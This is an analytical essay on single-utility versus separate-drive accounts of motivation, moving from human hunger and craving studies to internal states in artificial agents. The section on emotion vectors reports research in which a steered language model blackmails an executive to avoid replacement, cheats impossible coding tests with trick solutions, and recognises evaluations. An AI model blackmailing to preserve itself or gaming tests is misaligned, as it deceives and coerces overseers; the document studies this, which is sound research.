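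So nobody could tell from the woman's choice of restaurant whether she has one stable preference or a planner and a doer. Her choice of dish at lunch would be more informative, because when both dishes are available, she always resists a mild craving in Gul and Pesendorfer's model but usually gives in to it in Bénabou and Pycia's. But if she gives in only on some days, her craving may have been stronger on those days.

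Gul and Pesendorfer's model does rule out some behaviour. It assumes that only the most tempting item on a menu matters, so adding crisps to a menu that already includes a more tempting cake should do no harm. More generally, it assumes set betweenness: if one menu is at least as good as another, a menu that combines them is no better than the first and no worse than the second. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that this fails if temptations add up or arise at random, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that it excludes plausible kinds of temptation that may matter in practice. Someone who would pay to have the crisps removed while the cake stayed would violate set betweenness. She might have separate drives for sweet and salty food, each of which takes effort to resist, or a single system that tires a little more with each temptation.

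Commitment is also hard to use as evidence in practice. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered commitment contracts in a gym experiment with 1,248 people. Many signed contracts to go more often, and the contracts did increase attendance. But about half of those people also signed contracts to go *less* often. At least some of those who signed both must have been confused or just agreeable. Taking up a contract had little connection with the gap between people's plans and their behaviour, and making people more aware of this gap reduced their demand for contracts. Refusing commitment is weak evidence too, because a person who needs it may still want to keep her options open in case her plans change.

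### Which goods the state affects

A drive for food should change how much people want food but not most of their other choices. Loewenstein's narrower equation, in which hunger affects only the value of food, also predicts this.

Effects on unrelated goods are no more decisive. The general version of his equation allows them. A theory of separate drives has to explain how a drive for heroin or relief affects choices about money a year from now, but it could do so if the drive competes with the process that weighs future outcomes, because weakening that process would affect every long-term choice.

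The experiments on sexual arousal are also ambiguous because, as Imhoff and Schmidt point out, people might give less inhibited answers either because arousal makes sex more attractive or because it weakens restraint. Their results make a general loss of inhibition less likely, but restraint could still weaken for sex alone. A single function can represent both changes as a higher value for sex, while in a theory of separate processes they are different events.

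Loewenstein proposed a more useful version of the test. He expected a hungry person to make short-sighted choices between food now and food tomorrow, even if she will be just as hungry tomorrow, but not between food tomorrow and food the day after. If she has one utility function and forecasts correctly, hunger should make her value both meals more, and if it multiplies both values by the same amount, her willingness to wait should not change. Projection bias doesn't predict impatience here either, since her present and future states are the same. If hunger still made her choose the immediate meal, the value of food alone would not explain her choice. A natural explanation would be a separate drive that responds only to food within reach.

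None of the experiments on hunger and patience held tomorrow's hunger fixed in this way. The closest comparison again comes from Amsterdam, where people who were full on both occasions shifted more towards unhealthy snacks at the last minute than people who were hungry on both. If available food triggered a drive to eat it, that would suggest a larger shift among the hungry people. However, so many of them had already planned on an unhealthy snack that few could switch to one.

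### Trade-offs or a takeover

Money should have very different effects on someone who values a drug highly and someone who has lost control. Suppose that craving puts people in a hot mode 30% of the time and that nobody in the hot mode responds to money. As an experimenter offers people more money to go without the drug, the share who take it will fall to 30% and stay there. If people have a single utility function, the share should keep falling. A single person's choices are less informative, because someone who values a dose at exactly $75 will switch abruptly from taking it when offered $74 to refusing it when offered $76.

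The evidence so far favours smooth trade-offs, since patients in withdrawal and craving smokers both responded to money. But their cravings may have been too mild for a takeover. Loewenstein thought that when a visceral factor is very intense, people will give up almost any amount of other things for a little of what they crave. He cites cocaine users who reported that during binges they thought of almost nothing but cocaine, and that sleep, money and the people they loved no longer mattered.

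If that is literally true, no experiment with affordable payments could distinguish an enormous value from a loss of control. Smooth trade-offs are also evidence only against the view that drives control behavior one at a time. If several drives contribute to a weighted sum, a person will trade one good for another just as smoothly as if she had a single evaluator.

### After the state has passed

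If choices depend only on present hunger or craving, they should return to normal as soon as the state does, whereas a separate process might keep affecting them for a while. In the clearest example, hungry mice kept choosing water after researchers had stopped stimulating their thirst cells.

The evidence from humans is weaker. Men's answers changed while they were aroused but were back to normal a day or more later. People's bids for a snack they craved fell only gradually, but the craving may have faded just as slowly. To test for persistence, researchers would need to end a craving quickly, check that it had gone, and see whether people still chose as though they had it.

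Even a clear result would not settle the question, because one could add the person's unfinished goal to s. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) argued that when preferences depend on the past, a committee is a better model than a single utility function. He imagines someone who keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered a mushroom one, and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered a pepperoni one. No fixed ranking of the toppings explains both refusals, and neither does indifference, since an indifferent person would be willing to swap. A committee of two does explain them, if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and both must agree to any trade.

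Wentworth extends this to any preferences over a finite set of possibilities, as long as they contain no cycles. A committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and a veto can always represent them. This includes preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different outcomes. She can never swap one for the other, so she has no preference between them, and a committee can represent that lack of preference. He concludes that people probably behave roughly like committees, since human choices depend so much on what came before.

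A committee can describe such a person, but the argument doesn't show that she contains one. A u(c,s) can describe her too, if s includes the city she came from. It then ranks New York and Boston correctly in each case without comparing the two versions of New York. It can also describe the pizza eater if s includes the pizza she already has. Owning a mug similarly changed what people thought it was worth.

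Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes misses out on gains and therefore has a reason to become a single utility maximiser. In their example, two people share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a switch to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a switch to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

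John and David can do better with a contract. John gives up his veto over switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over switching from anchovy to pepperoni. By making each concession apply only with a certain probability, they can keep the chance of anchovy the same and get pepperoni in some cases where they would have had mushroom. Whenever both concessions apply, the pair rank the three toppings as consistently as one person would.

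This requires both members to expect the same offers, and to look ahead when they agree to the contract even though they ignore the future when they trade. It also requires them to keep to the contract, which is a strong assumption when the members are hunger and a wish to lose weight. The nearest human equivalent may be the personal rules that Ainslie describes.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the claim that gaps in a person's preferences must lead to losses. He proves that she can keep the gaps and avoid the losses by planning ahead. She rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan and picks freely among the rest. In the pizza example, she would never settle for mushroom if she could see a way to get pepperoni. A reply to Petersen's article objects that this just fills in all the gaps at the first step, because after choosing a plan she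 behaves as though she had a definite ranking.

Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water, so it sets off towards one of them arbitrarily. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but that does not mean the mule preferred that option all along. This seems right, and it applies equally to the mice that chose food many times in a row. Their persistence shows that they had settled on a goal, but it is compatible with two drives, a committee or one evaluator that is slow to switch.

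### Doing it and disowning it

The heroin user who knew his search was a disastrous mistake seems to have had two valuations at once. Loewenstein also quotes Adam Smith's description of a man who trembles at what he is about to do at the height of his passion, and knows he is breaking rules he set himself in his "cool hours".

This is the most direct evidence for separate processes, and also the least reliable, because it consists mostly of stories told afterwards.

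Researchers could test such statements with real money. They could wait until a smoker is about to light up, then ask how much she would pay to have the cigarettes taken away. If she values only what she consumes, given her state, she should pay nothing to lose the option she is about to choose. She might still pay to get a cue out of sight, so the researchers could instead offer to lock the packet in a glass box in front of her. If she offered money and then smoked when they declined it, her offer and her smoking would reflect different rankings of the same options.

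Gul and Pesendorfer's model allows even this. With a strong craving, the woman at lunch eats the burger and gets a value of 2, but she would get 6 if it were not on the menu, so she would pay to have the waiter take it away. Bénabou and Pycia point out that the model avoids a conflict between morning and lunchtime only by introducing a conflict at lunchtime, between the dishes that tempt her and the dishes she chooses. A smoker who paid and smoked would refute an ordinary u(c,s), but not Gul and Pesendorfer's model. The remaining disagreement would be about whether to call two rankings in one formula one evaluator or two, and it would be largely verbal unless researchers could find the processes in the brain.

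For now, the human evidence on each test is as follows:

| Test | Human evidence | Which account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Do preferences reverse across states? | Yes, for snacks and drugs among other things | Neither |
| Do people mispredict the change? | Yes, for food, ice water and drugs | Neither |
| Do people pay for commitment? | Some do, but Carrera and colleagues found that many sign contradictory contracts | Neither, since a single preference over menus can explain it |
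| Does a state affect only the relevant goods? | Mostly for hunger and sexual arousal, less so for withdrawal and pain | Neither |
| Do people still make trade-offs in a hot state? | Yes, patients and smokers accepted money while craving | One utility function, but only against drives that take complete control |
| Do the effects outlast the state? | No clear sign of it, and no direct test | Neither |
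| Do people disown an act while doing it? | Yes, in individual case histories | Separate drives, weakly |

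## Internal-state variables in artificial agents

Making a person hungry also makes her irritable, bored or aware that she is in a hunger experiment, and researchers can't directly see how her brain decides what to pay for a sandwich. In an artificial agent, they can change one internal variable, leave everything else alone and read the program that turns the variable into choices. This should make it easier to tell whether choices come from one utility function or several drives, as long as the variable plays the same role in the agent as hunger does in a person.

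### What would count as hunger

The analogue of hunger would be an internal-state variable, a quantity inside the agent that changes which outcomes it pursues while its skills and surroundings stay the same. It should meet three conditions:

- **It persists.** The agent carries it from one moment to the next, so two copies of the agent can face the same situation and differ only in this respect.
- **It changes priorities.** A robot that slows down because its battery is low has lost an ability. A robot that goes to the charger instead of delivering a parcel has changed what it is pursuing.
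- **Setting it directly changes choice.** If researchers overwrite the number and the agent behaves as before, the number was only a by-product of something else. Hunger cells in mice pass this test, because a fed mouse starts eating again when researchers activate them.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context in a prompt can alter the decisions of agents built on language models. This matters to anyone who uses such agents, but a prompt alone does not count as an internal-state variable because it is part of the agent's surroundings. An agent can act as if it were hungry or afraid without being in either state.

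An observation alone does not qualify either. Agents with simulated needs show why.

### Agents with simulated needs

Yoshida and colleagues review artificial agents whose rewards depend on the state of a simulated body, according to Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic formula. Each meal adds to the agent's existing energy, so the energy level persists by design, and a designer can start the agent at any level.

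Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used such agents to study helping. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

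The researchers varied whether the agent with the food could see its partner's energy level and whether the partner's need counted, at half weight, towards that agent's own drive.

| | Partner's need does not count | Partner's need counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot see partner's energy** | Rarely passes food | Passes food often, needed or not |
| **Can see partner's energy** | Rarely passes food | Passes food mainly when the partner is low |

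The difference between the columns follows from the drive values. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. If a well-fed agent passes the food instead of eating it, it has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.3. If the partner's need doesn't count, nothing offsets this increase. If it counts at half weight, feeding a hungry partner reduces the agent's own drive by about 1.5.

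Seeing its partner starve doesn't change an agent's priorities unless something in the agent makes the partner's state matter to it. This result follows largely from the design, since Yoshida and Man had already worked out that an agent with only its own needs should always eat. But they found the same pattern in two more complex worlds, where agents had to carry the food to each other.

The helpful agent's program has a single network and adds half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, though an observer might say that the agent has one drive to eat and another to help.

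### Learning when to want what

Yoshida and Man fixed the weight on the partner's need in advance. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns to adjust the weights on its objectives as its situation changes.

The agent lives on a grid of nine squares with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy, and every action costs one. A battery restores its energy, while fruit earns achievement points but no energy. The agent can also ask for help, which ends the run. Training has two stages:

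1. An inner controller learns how to act under any mix of weights on achievement and energy. The researchers then freeze it, so the agent's skills no longer change.
2. An outer network learns to set the weights at each step. It earns a point for every step the agent survives, and nothing for fruit or batteries.

Suppose the inner controller predicts that a trip to the tree will yield 5 units of achievement and use 2 units of energy, while a trip to the battery box will yield no achievement and 8 units of energy. With weights of 0.9 on achievement and 0.1 on energy, the tree scores 4.3 and the box 0.8. With the weights swapped, the tree scores −1.3 and the box 7.2. The agent switches from the tree to the box, although the grid and the agent's skills are the same.

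Liu and colleagues compared the learned weights with several alternatives over 200,000 runs:

| What sets the agent's priorities | Steps survived | Fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights throughout (the best fixed mix) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Rule: favour energy when 3 units or fewer are left | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Rule: energy while any battery remains, then achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 |
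| No weights: a separate controller trained only to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The rule most like hunger, which favours energy when energy is low, did worse than keeping the weights fixed. The battery rule achieved about four fifths of the outer network's improvement over fixed weights. Learning therefore worked, but in this small world a person could have written down most of what the network learned.

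A network rewarded only for survival sometimes favours fruit, probably because doing so keeps the agent going for a few more steps. In 93% of the moments when the network put nearly all the weight on achievement, no battery was left. At that point, an inner controller driven only by energy tends to ask for help, which ends the run. The controller trained directly on survival does not have this problem and almost ignores the tree.

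The weights clearly meet two of the conditions for an internal-state variable. When the researchers fixed them by hand, the same controller on the same grid collected an average of 1.99 fruits with all the weight on achievement and 0.43 with all of it on energy. But the weights do not persist, because the outer network has no memory and recalculates them at every step. They often stayed at one extreme for two or three steps, but only because the situation had not changed enough to shift them. By contrast, the mice kept choosing water after researchers had stopped stimulating their thirst cells.

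The agent's energy persists, but it also limits how many more steps the agent can take. An agent that seeks energy when it runs low may therefore be doing so only to keep going, without any change in what it prefers. To treat energy as the analogue of hunger, researchers would have to separate its effect on the agent's priorities from its effect on what the agent can still achieve, for example by giving the outer network a false energy reading.

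This agent fits both accounts of motivation. It estimates achievement and energy separately, and the influence of each estimate depends on the state, as it does with drives. One goal also shaped all the weights, and the agent adds the estimates into a single score, so u(c,s) describes it equally well. Both descriptions remain correct even though we can inspect the whole program, not just the agent's choices.

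However, they are not equally useful for every purpose. The agent asked for help in 64% of runs, compared with 3% for the controller trained directly on survival. Someone would need to know the agent's underlying objectives to predict this, not just that it had learned to survive.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

Developers do not normally give language models an energy level or a set point. If these models have anything like a hot state, it must have come from training on text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

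A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and represents each one as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector" for that emotion, such as desperation. Researchers can "steer" the model by adding this vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

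In one test, the model manages a fictional company's email and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it must write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution can. The table shows how often the model used blackmail in the first test and, in the second, a trick that passes the speed test without doing the job properly. The steering strength was 5% of the typical size of the model's activations.

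| | Blackmail | Trick solution |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 22% | 30% |
| **More desperate** | 72% | 100% |
| **Less desperate** | 0% | 0% |
| **More calm** | 0% | 0% |
| **Less calm** | 66% | 100% |

The 50-point rise in blackmail is about as large as the effect of hunger on snack choices in Amsterdam. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when steering suppressed desperation to about 70% when it amplified desperation.

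The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model because the released version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. They show that the vector can change behaviour, but they don't measure how often the released model would behave this way.

Steering can also interfere with skills. A little added anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. This looks more like bad planning than a change of priorities. Desperation in the coding task is a clearer case of changed priorities, because the model looked for a shortcut competently and its written reasoning showed no obvious emotion.

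Adding happiness and adding sadness both reduced blackmail, so the effect depends on the particular state, not just on how good or bad the feeling is. The same is true of people's attitudes to financial risk.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted similar vectors from two open models and found that their main axis correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for Claude was 0.81. The vectors could be arranged this way without affecting any choice, so these correlations are not evidence of a motivational state.

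The vectors differ from shards in their origin. According to shard theory, rewards build shards, but Sofroniew and colleagues think the model acquired most of its emotion concepts earlier, while learning to predict what people and fictional characters would say next.

### Changing an option or changing the agent

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting spreadsheets or being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual scale, the model would then choose an activity over a previously equal one 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile", instead of 50%.

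This is more like improving the smell of one dish than making a diner hungry. Hunger changes the value of many things at once, by different amounts, without anyone having to specify which ones.

The same limit applies to an even larger effect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg and colleagues, 2026) describes a "preference vector" in the model Gemma. The researchers added the vector to the description of one task and subtracted it from the description of another. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which description had the vector added and which had it subtracted, even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

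*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that removing the preference vector left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and that steering had no effect in a larger model. The vector can therefore override Gemma's choices without being the main thing that normally determines them. No steering experiment can show by itself that a variable normally determines choices, which is a reason to test removing the variable as well as adding to it.

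Williams also describes a candidate internal-state variable that applies to the whole agent. Han and colleagues trained a small language model to navigate a maze and compared its activations after good and bad outcomes. The difference defined an axis that also tracked success on unrelated problems. Steering the model towards the bad end of this axis made it less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to second-guess its reasoning endlessly. Steering had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze.

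Han and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Williams objects that such an estimate is not yet a motive, because a calm chess player can know that she is losing without feeling bad about it. Constant second thoughts might also be a loss of skill.

In the most natural test of motivation so far, Ren and colleagues let models end a conversation at any point. Models tended to leave the kinds of conversation that they rated as making them less happy, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Training could also explain the tendency, if models learn that certain topics are inappropriate and therefore both leave such conversations and give them low ratings. Williams suggests keeping the conversation the same and steering the model's activations instead. If the model then left more often, the internal state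 would have changed what it pursued.

### Whether the state lasts

The emotion vectors in Claude mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the model's own character or somebody in a story. A person who has had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. They did not find a lasting state, but they do not rule one out.

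The model can still behave consistently because it has access to earlier text. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Activity in the model's later layers differed between the versions throughout the description. The model could produce this difference by retrieving the earlier remark whenever it was relevant, without maintaining a mood in between.

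Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for a system built this way. They may be right when the aim is to predict behaviour, since a state that the model reliably rebuilds at every word could have the same effects as one that it stores. But the lack of persistence makes the comparison with hunger much weaker. Two people can want different things from the same menu because only one of them has had lunch, whereas two copies of a language model that have processed the same text have no such difference unless researchers steer one of them. In the blackmail test, the state persisted because the researchers steered the model throughout.

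Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object more broadly, in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, that Claude's vectors merely change what the model is likely to write, as any other feature of the text would. In people, by contrast, an emotion such as fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and shifts motivation while it lasts.

Their point about duration is well supported, but they are too confident about the rest. The network's structure is fixed, but its attention to each earlier word depends on its activations, so steering could change that too. Williams notes that none of the three main studies tested for effects on attention, memory or the interpretation of ambiguous situations. The jump from 22% to 72% is also at least some evidence of a change in what the model will do to achieve its goal.

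Engineers can also build persistence into an agent. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) adds a separate mood variable that carries over from step to step. The researchers measured how far the agent's path out of a low mood differed from its path into one. Without the mood variable, the difference was zero, as expected if only the present input matters. It was 4.36 with a simple carry-over and 21.19 when the mood also had strong momentum. This shows that the mood lasts, as designed, but not that it changes which outcomes the agent pursues.

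*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model's activations reset when a conversation ends, and proposes storing emotion vectors and adding them back when a similar situation comes up. The model would then have something closer to a remembered feeling than to a note that the last attempt went badly.

### Could an agent have an empathy gap?

An agent that makes no forecasts can't have an empathy gap, and most agents with simulated needs make none. They learn by trial and error which action works best at each energy level. Yoshida and colleagues also discuss agents that have an accurate model of their own bodies but not of where the food is. Such an agent could predict exactly when it will be hungry but still mispredict what it will want then, if its designers had given it a poor model of its own priorities.

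Liu and colleagues' inner controller makes an extreme version of this mistake. It estimates the results of an action using its present weights for the rest of the run, although the outer network may change them at the next step. This corresponds to an alpha of 1 in the projection-bias model. While all the weight is on energy, the controller gives no value to fruit at any future step. The outer network can partly compensate, because its training depends on how long the agent actually survives, not on the inner controller's estimates.

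A language model can answer questions about its future behaviour, so researchers could run the same two-by-two design on it as Read and van Leeuwen ran on office workers. They would steer it, or not, when it makes the forecast, and steer it, or not, when it acts. The invented forecasts below are for the blackmail test, where the true rates are 72% with added desperation and 22% without:

| | Forecast for acting with added desperation | Forecast for acting without it |
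|---|---|---|
| **Desperation added when forecasting** | 72% | 42% |
| **No steering when forecasting** | 42% | 22% |

In this example, the unsteered model underestimates the effect of desperation by 30 of the 50 points, a cold-to-hot gap with an alpha of 0.6. The steered model overestimates how often it would blackmail when calm by 20 points, a hot-to-cold gap with an alpha of 0.4.

The cells in which the state stays the same are essential. An unsteered model is quite likely to say that it would never blackmail anyone while unsteered, because developers train models to disapprove of blackmail. If that prediction were wrong, the error would have nothing to do with a change of state. A choice would be more informative than a statement. Before a coding task, for example, researchers could offer the model the chance to give up its access to the test files. A model that expected to be tempted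 to cheat, and wanted to avoid it, would have a reason to accept.

Inexperience is a harder problem, because a model normally has no record of what it did when somebody steered it. A bad forecast might resemble the mistake of someone who has never put a hand in ice water. Researchers could first show the model transcripts of its own steered behaviour, but a correct forecast might then only repeat the transcripts.

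### How well models predict themselves

Existing studies of self-prediction suggest what to expect, though they change the prompt or the training rather than an internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several of them. Laine and colleagues found that models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good at predicting their own answers to hypothetical prompts. But when two decision rules applied equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour were more accurate than other models trained to predict that same behaviour.

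In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Plunkett and colleagues tested whether language models can report how much weight they give to different considerations. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose things like flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly assigned priorities. When asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. The correlation was about zero for models without this training, so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense.

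The training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they later recalled without examining how they choose. This matters for empathy gaps because a stored fact such as "I care a lot about price" would stay the same even when an internal state changed how much weight the model gave to price. The model would then be confidently wrong about its own preferences.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a design that comes close to measuring an alpha. A model gives an immediate answer to an ethical dilemma, predicts what it would conclude after careful reasoning, and then reasons and answers again. If the model gives an option a 40% chance at first, predicts 50% and reaches 80% after reasoning, its prediction covers only 10 of the 40 points of change, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.75. However, reasoning adds text for the model to read, so this would be a gap between two ways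 of answering, not between two internal states.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided if they had been told something different. The subtitle of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls what language models say about themselves generic, and a generic self-description would be a poor guide to an unusual state.

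In the self-blinding paper, the researchers let a model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and see what the copy decides, a remedy that people don't have. If the model could also steer the copy toward desperation, it could find out what it would do in that state without having to imagine it.
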